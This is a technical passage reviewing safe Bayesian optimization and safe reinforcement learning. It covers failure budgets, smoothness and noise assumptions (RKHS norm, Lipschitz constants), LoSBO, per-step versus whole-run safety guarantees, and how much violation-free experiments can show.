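### Accepting some early violations

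A designer without a safe seed can allow a limited number of violations instead. *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures* (2020) allows at most $B$ failures in $T$ trials. Its algorithm explores the safe areas it has found and takes risks outside them when it has nothing more to learn inside them. The paper restricts this approach to applications that are not safety-critical.

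Counting failures gives a slight overshoot the same weight as a crash. *VABO* (2021) therefore lets the designer score each violation by its severity and sets a budget for the total score. For example, if the score is the square of the number of degrees by which a motor overheats, a budget of 30 allows 30 violations of one degree but only one of five degrees. With a budget of zero, the problem resembles the one SafeOpt solves, and with an unlimited budget, violations during learning don't matter.

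*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) includes an algorithm that uses violations to correct its confidence intervals. After each trial, it updates a number that determines the multiplier $\beta$:

$$\Delta_{t+1}=\Delta_t+\eta\,(\text{err}_t-\alpha),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the target violation rate and $\eta$ is the step size. With a target of 5% and $\eta=0.1$, a violation raises the number by 0.095 and a safe trial lowers it by 0.005, so 19 safe trials cancel out one violation. This can correct intervals that are too narrow, but only after something has gone wrong.

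*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) judges safety by the upper confidence bound, which allows it to search separate safe regions. The paper argues that in many applications, a certain share of randomly chosen options is safe. Its guarantee applies to each step separately. If the bound is optimistic, the guarantee is weak for an option that only just passes the test. For example, if the bound is one standard deviation above the mean, such an option has only a 16% probability of being safe. To guarantee 90%, the "upper" bound would have to be 1.28 standard deviations below the mean.

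Liu and colleagues' second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, starts without a known safe policy, so it also allows some violations of its budget on expected cost.

Early violations are tolerable if each one does little damage, the damage is reversible and someone notices it. A poor film recommendation meets these conditions, and so does the fall of a laboratory pendulum that someone can set upright again. Baumann and colleagues warn that the failures EIC caused on their pendulum would severely damage a more fragile robot. Fiedler and colleagues list automated deep brain stimulation among the applications of SafeOpt-type methods, and even one bad trial of it could harm a patient. A failure budget is useless for a planetary rover if the first failure leaves the rover stuck in a crater.

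## The assumptions about smoothness and noise

To certify any option outside its safe seed, an agent must assume how much $g$ can change between options and how wrong its readings can be. The theorems require a numeric value for each assumption, either a Lipschitz constant $L$ or a bound $B$ on the RKHS norm of $g$ for smoothness, and either a level $R$ or a limit on the largest error for noise.

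### A dip between two measurements

Suppose a rover with a perfect sensor has measured $g=0.5$ at two points 1 metre apart. The threshold is $h=0$, and the rover has to decide whether the midpoint is safe. One smooth function through both readings stays close to 0.5 between them. Another dips to −0.1 at the midpoint. Repeating the measurements can't distinguish the two functions, because they agree at both points.

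Knowing $L$ can settle whether the midpoint is safe. For $g$ to reach −0.1 there, it must fall by 0.6 within half a metre, which requires an $L$ of at least 1.2 per metre. With a known bound of $L=1$, the lowest possible value at the midpoint is 0, which is still safe. With a bound of $L=2$, the value could be −0.5.

An assumed bound on the RKHS norm has the same effect. With a squared exponential kernel and a length scale of 1 metre, the smoothest function through both readings has a norm of 0.56. A function that also dips to −0.1 at the midpoint has a norm of at least 3.8. With a bound of 2, $g$ must be at least 0.21 at the midpoint, but with a bound of 4 it could be as low as −0.14.

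A reading at the midpoint would show whether it is safe, but the rover must certify the midpoint as safe before it can go there. Taking measurements closer together only makes the possible dip between them narrower. With readings every centimetre, a dip of the same depth needs a slope of 120 per metre, and a smooth function can be that steep.

Exact readings therefore give a lower limit on the norm but no upper limit. In the example, the rover can prove that the norm is at least 0.56, but no reading at the two points can prove that it is below 4. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known formulas for the RKHS norm of a general kernel and found that numerical methods based on them can also estimate only lower bounds.

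Assuming that $g$ belongs to the RKHS is not enough either, because this only means that its norm is finite. With many common kernels, the RKHS contains functions arbitrarily close to any continuous function on a bounded domain, including one with a narrow dip. Fiedler and colleagues note that many other kernel methods need only this weaker assumption because they never use the value of the norm. SafeOpt needs the value to compute $\beta_t$.

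Recent methods for unknown dynamics have the same requirement. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) states that estimating the worst-case model error is impossible in general, and assumes a known norm bound for each coordinate of the dynamics. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* also assumes a known $B$. Its safe seed requires at least one policy that stays below the budget under every model whose norm is at most $B$, so a designer who raises $B$ to be careful may no longer have a safe seed.

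### How often β = 2 fails

Many researchers avoid the question by fixing $\beta$ at 2 or 3 in their experiments. Fiedler and colleagues tested how this affects safety. They generated 100 random functions with an RKHS norm of exactly 10, using a squared exponential kernel with a length scale of about 0.14. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets, each with 100 readings at random positions between 0 and 1, and with normal noise of standard deviation 0.1. They computed GP intervals with the correct kernel and $\beta=2$, and counted a data set as a failure if the function fell outside its interval at any point on a fine grid.

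On average, the intervals failed in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, which is close to the maximum for counts between 0 and 10,000 with this average, so the intervals must have failed almost always for some functions and rarely for many others. The functions range over inputs from −2 to 2 in the preprint, but from 0 to 1 in the published version by Fiedler and colleagues. If the wider range is correct, some failures may have occurred far from any reading.

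A wrong interval does harm only if it leads the agent to try an unsafe option, so they also ran SafeOpt itself. They set the threshold 0.2 standard deviations below the function's average value, so that only some options were safe. For $L$ they used 1.1 times the function's steepest slope, and they started each run from a random safe option. With $\beta=2$, SafeOpt tried an unsafe option in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on one function.

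Real-β-SafeOpt, which computes $\beta_t$ from the determinant formula, had no violations on the same function when it used the true norm of 10 and $\delta=0.01$. With the norm set to 2.5, it had violations in 1,338 runs, more than 13 times the 1% that $\delta$ allows.

The table gives their results for all 100 functions, with 10,000 runs per function. Final performance, measured after 20 trials, is 0% if the option the algorithm considers best is exactly at the threshold and 100% if it is the best option overall.

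| Setting | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta=2$ | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Norm set to 2.5 | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| True norm, 10 | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Norm set to 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

The counts of 2,862 and 1,338 thus describe the worst of the 100 functions. With the norm set to 2.5, the average failure rate was below 1%. But the theorem's 1% limit applies to every function with a norm up to $B$, and an engineer's one machine may have the function that fails in 13% of runs.

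A designer could increase $\beta$ until the violations stop, but each violation is an accident on the real machine. Fiedler and colleagues therefore regard SafeOpt with a hand-picked $\beta$ as a cautious optimiser, which may suit a robot that can withstand a few crashes.

### When the norm bound is too large

A very large $B$ guards against a dangerous underestimate, but it can also prevent runs from starting. Doubling the bound from its true value raised the share of runs that never started from 30% to 68% (last two rows of the table).

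No sensor error in this comparison exceeded 0.01, so the sensor was not the problem. With the settings used ($\lambda=R=0.01$), the determinant formula gives a half-width of 0.23 after 20 readings at a single option if $B=10$, and 0.46 if $B=20$, even though a single reading is already within 0.01 of the true value. Each run had only 20 trials, so a seed with a small margin could use them all without certifying a neighbour.

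With more trials, these intervals would eventually become narrow enough. But the agent can get stuck permanently if it also certifies new options with $B$ and the kernel distance instead of $L$, as Tokmak and colleagues' algorithm does. Suppose the options lie on a grid with a spacing of 0.05 length scales and the seed is 0.5 above the threshold. With a squared exponential kernel, the agent must allow for a drop of 0.25 to the nearest option if $B=5$, but 1.25 if $B=25$. In the second case it can never leave the seed, even with a perfect sensor. In an example from Tokmak and colleagues, a bound five times the true norm prevented the algorithm from certifying any option.

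A finer grid would help, but it quickly becomes too large with several parameters to tune. It is also hard to tell what a generous norm bound would be, since Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive one from realistic engineering knowledge except in trivial cases.

### LoSBO: certifying from a single reading

Fiedler and colleagues propose to remove the norm from the safety rule altogether. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), needs a Lipschitz constant $L$ and a number $E$ that the noise never exceeds in either direction. After a reading $y_t$ at option $x_t$, it certifies every option $x$ for which

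$$y_t-E-L\,d(x_t,x)\ge h.$$

For example, let $y_t=0.9$, $E=0.1$, $L=2$ and $h=0$. The true value at $x_t$ is at least 0.8, and $g$ can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, so every option within 0.4 of $x_t$ is safe.

The proof is again by induction from the safe seed. If every option certified so far is safe, so is the next measurement, and any option $x$ that it certifies satisfies

$$g(x)\ \ge\ g(x_t)-L\,d(x_t,x)\ \ge\ y_t-E-L\,d(x_t,x)\ \ge\ h.$$

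The proof differs from SafeOpt's only in the second inequality, which uses the noise limit $E$ instead of a confidence interval. The proof contains no $\delta$, so if $L$ and $E$ are correct, LoSBO never tries an unsafe option.

LoSBO still uses a GP, but only to decide which certified option to measure next. The designer can set $\beta$ to 2 or adjust the kernel during the run without affecting safety, although a bad choice makes the search less efficient.

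The designer may want to set $E$ to twice the actual noise limit. An option whose true value is exactly at the threshold $h$ is safe, but noise can push its reading below $h$, which might lead an operator to make an emergency stop. With the doubled $E$, the true value of every newly certified option exceeds $h$ by at least the noise limit, so its readings never fall below $h$.

In return, LoSBO gives up SafeOpt's guarantee of eventually finding a nearly optimal option among those it can safely reach. That guarantee depends on using the same intervals to choose measurements and to certify options. In LoSBO, the GP may be wrong about which options are worth measuring. If its upper bound at the edge of the certified set is too low, the algorithm won't treat that edge as a potential expander and may never measure it, even though one reading there would let it certify a large new area as safe.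 Fiedler and colleagues suspect that such cases exist but didn't see any in their experiments.

In those experiments, LoSBO had no violations, failed to start in only 0.018% of runs and had a final performance of 90.90%, better than all the settings in the table. It outperformed Real-β-SafeOpt partly because a single reading gave it the function's value to within $E=0.02$, while the GP intervals were still wide. But the test also favoured LoSBO, because Fiedler and colleagues computed $L$ from the function itself, which no designer could do for an unknown function. They also chose seeds from a region where the function was at least $E$ above the threshold, which makes it easier for LoSBO to certify a neighbour.

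SafeOpt and LoSBO both search a grid, which is impractical with more than about three parameters. LoS-GP-UCB doesn't need a grid, because the options that a single reading certifies as safe form a ball around the option tested, and a standard optimiser can search each ball for the option with the highest upper bound. In one-dimensional tests, LoS-GP-UCB performed slightly worse than LoSBO but better than Real-β-SafeOpt.

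### Is a Lipschitz constant easier to know?

Tokmak and colleagues object that $L$ and the noise limit are also unknown, and that estimating $L$ is about as hard as estimating the RKHS norm. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) also describes bounding $L$ as "not trivial" in practice. It suggests a sensitivity analysis, which measures how strongly the result depends on each parameter, or a simulation.

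Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, reply that engineers can interpret $L$ and derive it from physical knowledge or an accurate simulation. Engineers still have to judge in each case whether the result is reliable.

The reply's argument that a Lipschitz constant is easier to interpret than an RKHS norm is convincing. A geologist could understand and dispute a statement such as "the slope changes by at most 2° per metre". The RKHS norm depends on the kernel and the size of the domain. A function with the same bump in 100 widely separated places has ten times the norm of a function with one such bump, although the Lipschitz constant is the same.

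However, an interpretable $L$ can still be wrong. The hidden dip is an equally serious problem for $L$, because readings can show that a function is steep in one place but can't rule out a steeper slope elsewhere. Fiedler and colleagues themselves reject estimating $L$ from data for safety-critical uses, because the trials that supply the data must already be safe.

Estimating $L$ is particularly difficult in controller tuning. Tokmak and colleagues describe a system whose distance from its target is multiplied by a setting $a$ at every step. If it starts at a distance of 1 and runs for 100,000 steps, it ends at 0.00005 with $a=0.9999$ and at about 22,000 with $a=1.0001$. An engineer who estimated $L$ from clearly stable settings would get a value far too small for the edge of stability, where the safety rule most depends on it.

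### Estimating the norm from random functions

Tokmak and colleagues estimate the RKHS norm during the run. At each iteration, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions consistent with the readings so far, each a sum of several hundred kernel bumps. The readings determine the weights of some bumps, and the algorithm draws the other weights and positions at random.

It then calculates the norm of every random function, discards some of the largest norms, and uses the largest one left. Using the largest norm overall would be the most cautious choice, but one extreme function could then determine the bound. With a 10% tolerance for underestimates and 99% confidence, the algorithm may discard nearly 80 of the 1,000. A neural network also predicts the norm from the data, and the algorithm uses that prediction if it is higher, but the guarantee doesn't depend on the network.

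As readings accumulate, the random functions can vary less between measured points, and the estimated norm falls. The algorithm can also estimate separate norms for small regions around its measurements. This helps because $g$ is often roughest in unsafe areas that the agent won't visit, and a single norm for the whole domain would have to account for those areas.

The method replaces the known bound with the assumption that the norms of the random functions and the norm of $g$ are independent draws from the same probability distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that $g$ is fixed, that nobody can sample from the distribution that generated it, and that they are therefore essentially in a Bayesian setting. Knowing $B$ would give a guarantee for every function with norm up to $B$, whereas this method requires $g$ to be typical of the random functions it generates.

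Which functions count as typical depends on the designer's settings. In the experiments, a random function on the whole domain was a sum of 500 bumps with weights between −1 and 1. Before any data are collected, the average squared norm of such a function is 500/3, so a typical norm is about 13. If the weights ranged from −2 to 2, the typical norm would be about 26. The designer no longer has to guess $B$ directly, but choosing these settings has a similar effect.

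The safety guarantee is also weaker. With the published settings, the theorem allows a 10% chance of underestimating the norm and a 1% chance of wrong intervals. The probability of a safe run is therefore at least $0.9\times0.99=0.891$, and this bound holds only with 99% confidence in the sample of random functions.

Tokmak and colleagues tested the estimate on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, and it was too low for two of them, well within the 10% allowance. But the test functions were also sums of randomly placed bumps, so the result provides little evidence about a function that is smooth except for one narrow dip.

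They also compared the full algorithm with SafeOpt on a function with a norm of 5. SafeOpt tried unsafe options when its bound on the norm was 1, and didn't find the best option in the available trials when the bound was 25. The full algorithm found the best option without a safety violation.

A more realistic test used six simulated control tasks, including a lunar lander and a four-legged robot. Tokmak and colleagues first trained a policy for each task, then changed the simulation, for example by adding wind. The algorithm then tuned up to eight numbers to improve the policy by adding a constant correction to each action. It improved the reward in all six tasks without violating the constraint. SafeOpt with a small norm bound often violated the constraint and crashed the lander in some trials. With a large bound, it mostly explored too cautiously or stopped early.

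The algorithm tuned two controller parameters on a real Furuta pendulum for 30 iterations. All trials were safe, and the controller improved significantly. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) continues research on the estimate itself, testing an error bound based on an estimated norm for a function fitted to 50 data points.

### Wrong kernel settings

A norm bound applies only to a particular kernel, which the designer also has to choose. Suppose $g$ is a single bump of height 1 that matches a squared exponential kernel with length scale $\ell$, so its norm under that kernel is 1. If the designer assumes a length scale 40% too long, the norm of the same bump is 1.9. If the assumed length scale is too long by a factor of $\sqrt2$ or more, the norm is infinite, so no value of $B$ is correct even though the designer has chosen the right type of kernel.

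A length scale that is too short is less dangerous. With half the true length scale, the norm of the bump is only 1.2. But each reading gives the agent less information about neighbouring options, so it explores more slowly.

Fiedler and colleagues tested both errors with Matérn kernels. With a length scale four times too long, Real-β-SafeOpt violated safety even though it used the true norm for the correct kernel. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs, but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. The average can't be higher than the worst case, so at least one of these figures must be wrong, though both are far above the allowed 1%. With a length scale five times too short, the algorithms found worse options.

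They also used a squared exponential kernel with the correct length scale for functions generated with a rougher Matérn kernel. This hardly changed performance, and they suspect that the length scale matters more than the type of kernel. None of these errors can make LoSBO unsafe, because its safety rule doesn't use the kernel.

In ordinary optimisation, programs often fit the length scale to the data as they go. This is risky when safety depends on the kernel. If all the readings come from a gently sloping part of $g$, a long length scale fits them well, and the resulting intervals may be too narrow to include a steep drop just outside the certified set.

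### Noise that is sometimes very large

LoSBO requires that the noise never exceed a fixed bound $E$, but normally distributed noise has no bound. Suppose the designer sets $E$ to three standard deviations. Each reading then has about a 0.135% chance of being too high by more than $E$, so the chance of at least one such reading in 1,000 is 74%. A single such reading may be enough to cause an accident, because LoSBO never removes an option from its certified set.

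The GP intervals depend less on any single reading, but they require a noise level $R$ that is correct for every option. Noise often varies between options, for instance when a controller close to instability gives much less repeatable results than a stable one. A designer who measured $R$ at the seed would then underestimate the noise near the threshold.

Some sensors also have *heavy-tailed* noise, in which very large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. For example, Student's $t$-distribution with ten degrees of freedom produces a value above 4.14 once in 1,000 draws, almost 60 times as often as a standard normal distribution. Such noise isn't sub-Gaussian for any $R$, so the usual theorems don't apply.

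The scenario-programming method by Tokmak and colleagues handles both problems because it bounds each error using simulated noise. If the designer accepts a 10% chance that the next error exceeds its bound and wants 99.9% confidence over the run, the method needs 71 draws at the first step and 158 at the hundredth. If the noise depends on the option, the method draws from that option's distribution. A single error above its bound doesn't necessarily make the interval wrong, because $\beta_t$ depends on the sum of the squared bounds.

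Tokmak and colleagues present this guarantee as if it held for the whole run, but it holds only for each step separately. Their proof also doesn't show that the algorithm will finish in finite time, because the sum of squared bounds may make $\beta_t$ grow too quickly. They checked how quickly $\beta_t$ grows in only one experiment.

In a one-dimensional test with uniform noise, the method performed about as well as SafeOpt with standard intervals. In a second test, the noise followed the $t$-distribution above, multiplied by one fifth of the option's value. SafeOpt with standard intervals tried an unsafe option, while the new method did not. But SafeOpt used $R=0.00001$, and the noise at an option with value 0.5 had a standard deviation of 0.11, more than 10,000 times as large. The failure may therefore be due to the wrong noise level rather than the heavy tails.

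The method also tuned two controller parameters for a simulated Franka robot arm for 200 iterations without violating the constraint. Tokmak and colleagues assumed normally distributed noise for this test.

The scenario method replaces only the assumption about noise, and still needs the RKHS norm of every safety function. The designer must also know the noise distribution well enough to sample from it, including its rare large errors. An error that occurs once in 1,000 readings on average has a 90% chance of not appearing in 100 calibration readings.

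## What the safety guarantee covers and what it leaves out

Suppose a designer has the right Lipschitz constant, noise level and safe seed. The harm that can still occur depends on exactly what the safety theorem limits. A short, typical example is the theorem that Murali and colleagues prove for CoLSafe-MDP, the rover algorithm that averages nearby readings. If their four assumptions hold and the agent follows the algorithm, then

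$$\Pr\left[\,g(s_t)\ge h\ \text{ for all } t\ge 0\,\right]\ \ge\ 1-\delta.$$

### The theorem phrase by phrase

The four assumptions concern the noise, the safe seed, the known Lipschitz constant and the weights in the average. The designer chooses the weights, so only the other three can be false. The problem definition also requires that the number of states is finite, that the agent knows where each action leads, and that $g$ depends on the state but not on time. If the rover skids into a neighbouring square, the theorem no longer applies, even if all four numbered assumptions are true.

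"Follows the algorithm" means the agent moves only between certified states and computes its intervals with the formula from the proof. The theorem doesn't apply if an operator sends the rover along another route or a programmer replaces the formula with a fixed multiplier.

The inequality $g(s_t)\ge h$ constrains one number per state. On a map with squares 1 metre wide, a single slope value may represent a whole square, so a square can pass the test even if it contains a short, steep ledge. The inequality applies at every step $t\ge0$, including the first exploratory ones.

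The terrain is fixed, so the probability is over the noise in the readings. If the rover repeated its run on the same terrain many times, with new noise each time, the long-run fraction of runs containing an unsafe step would be at most $\delta$. The proof gives a slightly better limit of $\delta/2$, because it divides $\delta$ equally between the reward and safety intervals, and only a wrong safety interval can lead to an unsafe step.

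But $\delta$ doesn't limit how many unsafe steps a failed run contains. If an interval is wrong and the agent certifies an unsafe square as safe, it may return there hundreds of times, because the lower bounds never fall.

### 99% for a step and 99% for a run

Some guarantees, such as the one for scenario programming, apply to each step separately. If each of 500 steps is safe with probability 99%, and the steps are independent, the probability of a run without violations is

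$$0.99^{500}\approx 0.007.$$

For the whole run to be safe with probability 99%, each step would have to be safe with probability 99.998%.

Steps are rarely independent in practice. If each step has a 1% risk of a violation and a single fault makes either every step unsafe or none, the whole run is safe with probability 99%. If instead no run has more than one violation, 100 steps at the same risk are enough to put one in every run. A 99% probability of safety at each step is therefore compatible with any probability from 0 to 99% that a whole 500-step run is safe.

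By the union bound, also called Boole's inequality, the chance of any unsafe step in a run is at most the sum of the step risks, whether or not the steps are independent. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this bound to replace a limit on the risk of a whole run with limits on single steps, because the original problem is extremely hard to solve directly. This can make the agent too cautious. Suppose a policy leads the rover onto an unsafe slope in 1% of runs, and the rover takes 50 steps to cross the slope. The step risks add up to 0.5, although the chance of a run with any unsafe step is only 0.01. A designer who requires the sum to be at most 0.01 would reject this policy. *Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System* (2020) reports that this approach produced policies significantly safer than required in its experiments.

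A planner that handles the whole-run safety probability exactly may use up the allowed risk to lower its cost. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a single decision. One option costs nothing but is always unsafe, and the other costs 1 and is safe half the time. The run must be safe with probability at least 25%. The policy with the lowest expected cost picks each option half the time, which meets the requirement exactly. Half of all runs therefore use the option that is certain to be unsafe, although always choosing the second option would make runs safe 50% of the time.

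The remedy excludes the cost of unsafe runs from the objective. It also lets the planner exclude safe runs beyond the required 25%, so extra safety adds nothing to the objective. Always choosing the second option is then as good as any other policy. In simulations of a delivery robot that had to succeed with probability 60%, this change reduced the average cost of successful runs from 21.8 to 19.7, but failed runs could have higher costs.

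In CoLSafe-MDP, the agent can't use the allowed failure probability $\delta$ to take deliberate risks, because it enters only states that it has certified as safe. $\delta$ covers only errors caused by unlucky noise.

### The chance that an assumption is false

The theorem's probability applies only if its assumptions are true. Suppose the designer thinks there is a 10% chance that the smoothness bound is wrong, and $\delta$ is 1%. In the worst case, a wrong bound always leads to an unsafe step, so the theorem limits the total risk only to

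$$0.1\times 1+0.9\times 0.01=0.109,$$

or 10.9%. Reducing $\delta$ to 0.01% lowers this figure only to about 10.0%. It is tempting to do so because a smaller $\delta$ costs little. In the earlier example with Chowdhury and Gopalan's formula, it would raise the multiplier from 2.72 to 2.78. But a designer who then reported a risk of 0.01% would be ignoring almost all of it.

LoSBO's safety proof has no $\delta$, but with the same doubt about its Lipschitz constant, the upper bound on its total risk is 10%.

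The real risk may be much lower than these limits, because $g$ may be steeper than assumed only in places the agent never visits. The 10% is also the designer's judgement and can't be derived from the theorem.

### What four guarantees allow

In their survey, Wachi and colleagues distinguish algorithms that guarantee safety during training from those that guarantee it only after convergence. They mark both DOPE and SNO-MDP as safe during training, but the two guarantees differ. For DOPE, Bura and colleagues call a policy safe if its *expected* cost is within the budget, whereas Wachi and Sui limit the probability that SNO-MDP ever takes an unsafe step.

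Other theorems, such as the one for OptCMDP, limit the total violation over all episodes. For the faster algorithms of Efroni and colleagues, the limit held only if safe episodes could cancel out violations in others. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) proved a limit without this cancellation for an algorithm of the faster type, adding terms that keep the weight on cost from oscillating so that the policy converges. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) later reduced the regret of this type of algorithm to order $\sqrt K$ over $K$ episodes, also without cancellation.

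For each kind of guarantee, the table gives one outcome that the guarantee allows. The budget is 5 per trip, a trip has 100 steps that cost at most 1 each, and the limit on total violation is $10\sqrt K$ after $K$ trips.

| Guarantee | Example | An outcome it allows |
|---|---|---|
| With probability 99%, every step is safe | CoLSafe-MDP | In one run out of 100, the rover drives into a crater on its first day |
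| Every policy's expected cost is within the budget | DOPE | One trip in 20 costs 100 and the others cost nothing |
| The total violation grows slowly | OptCMDP | The rover's policy is over budget by 5 on 200 of the first 10,000 trips and on 2,000 of the first million |
| The final policy's expected cost is within the budget | *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* | The rover ruins its wheels during training |

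In the last case, training can be long. With ten states, two actions, ten steps per episode and a slack of 3, the theorem guarantees a reward within 0.5 of the best only after about 890,000 episodes, even if the omitted constants are 1. During those episodes, the algorithm deliberately uses low estimates of cost, so its policies may exceed the budget.

A guarantee that begins after learning may be enough if the agent learns in a simulator, where an accident does no damage. Wachi and colleagues also recommend learning from recorded data, because the agent then doesn't act in the real environment during training. Relying on the resulting policy still requires evidence that the simulator or the data resembled the real environment.

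### Harms that a correct theorem leaves out

If $g$ measures slope, a flat patch of loose sand is rated very safe, even though the rover's wheels may sink into it. More slope readings would only increase confidence that the sand is safe. The designer could partly solve this by adding a second safety function for wheel slip, as in Berkenkamp and colleagues' extension of SafeOpt to several constraints. This requires a slip sensor and new assumptions about how slip varies between squares, and it doesn't help with hazards that nobody has thought of.

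The sensor may also measure the right quantity with a consistent bias. Suppose it always reports slopes as 3° gentler than they are. With more readings, the intervals close in on the wrong value. The theorem requires noise that averages out to zero, so it applies only if we define $g$ as the sensor's average reading rather than the true slope, which is what tips the rover over. A designer who knows that the bias is at most 3° can lower the limit from 25° to 22°. LoSBO's safety proof doesn't require errors to average out, so its noise limit $E$ already covers such a bias as long as the total error of a reading never exceeds $E$.

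Some harm appears too late to show up in the same step's safety reading. For example, a drug may be harmless at each dose but build up in the body. If the designer knows the safe total, the agent can track how much remains. Wachi and colleagues show that a limit on the total is equivalent to requiring each step's cost to stay within the remaining budget. With a daily limit of 10 units, a patient who has received 7 may get at most 3 more. The agent's state must include the running total, as Schmid and colleagues do with accumulated cost.

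When no simple total describes the harm, the agent can try to predict it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards* (2023) notes that penalties for disastrous behaviour are often "sparse and delayed", so an agent that considers only the present step may reach a state it can't recover from. Its method limits the predicted probability of leaving the safe states within a future time window. A neural network learns this probability by trial and error, so the agent needs some experience of the harm before the network can help prevent it.

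The environment may also change during the run. In CoLSafe-MDP, each new interval can only narrow the old one, so the agent reacts very slowly to a change. Suppose 100 readings near a square average 0.4 above the threshold, and a landslide then steepens the ground and lowers $g$ to 0.1 below the threshold. With Murali and colleagues' settings, the certified lower bound stays 0.3 above the threshold. The rover could take about 65 readings on the unsafe ground before its new interval stopped overlapping the old one. This lack of overlap is evidence that an assumption has failed, so the designer could at least program the rover to stop at that point.

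ST-SafeMDP handles gradual change by letting certificates expire, but it needs a known limit on how fast $g$ can change. For budgets, *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* allows costs to change arbitrarily between episodes, but its violation bound for that case lets episodes under the budget offset episodes over it. A drifting sensor causes the same difficulty as changing ground, and regularly measuring an object whose true value is known could reveal the drift.

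A safe agent may never find the best safe policy, because that policy may require states outside the safely reachable set. Suppose the best policy inside that set earns 5 per step, while a safe plateau beyond a narrow pass would earn 9. An agent that earns 5 is still optimal under SNO-MDP's theorem. If the pass has a slope of 24.5°, the limit is 25° and the confidence intervals have a half-width of 1°, an interval centred on the true slope extends to 25.5°, so the rover cannot certify the pass. A more accurate sensor might allow it to, or operators who already know that the pass is safe could add it to the seed. For controller parameters, GoSafe can reach a separate safe region with the help of a backup controller.

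### How much zero violations can show

An experiment can test a method together with its assumptions, which a theorem can't do. If the true probability of a violation per run is $p$, the probability of no violations in 100 independent runs is $(1-p)^{100}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives $p\approx0.03$, so if no violations occur, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3%. For $n$ runs without a violation, the bound is roughly $3/n$ once $n$ is large. A single violation in 100 runs would raise the bound to about 4.7%.

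Murali and colleagues report no violations for CoLSafe-MDP but don't state the number of runs, so readers can't calculate a bound on the failure rate. A single successful run would show only that the rate is below 95%.

Counting steps instead of runs makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If a rover takes 50,000 safe steps on one map, it may cross the same few squares thousands of times. The steps also share one terrain and one Lipschitz constant, so they aren't 50,000 independent tests.

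What counts as an independent run depends on the claim being tested. Repeating the experiment on one map with new noise tests the probability in the theorem, but only for that map. Using a new random map each time estimates the average failure rate over such maps, although the theorem should hold for every map that meets its assumptions. The average can be low even if the method often fails on one map, as it did on the worst function in Fiedler and colleagues' tests. The researcher must fix all settings before the test. The 3% bound is no longer valid if someone adjusts $\beta$ until the violations stop and reports only the last 100 runs.

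Accident-free runs can reduce the designer's doubt about an assumption, but mainly if a false assumption would cause frequent accidents. Suppose again that there is a 10% chance that the smoothness bound is wrong, and that a correct bound would practically rule out accidents. If a wrong bound caused an accident in 13% of runs, 100 accident-free runs would remove almost all doubt. If it caused an accident in only 0.5% of runs, 100 accident-free runs would lower the chance that the bound is wrong only from 10% to about 6%.
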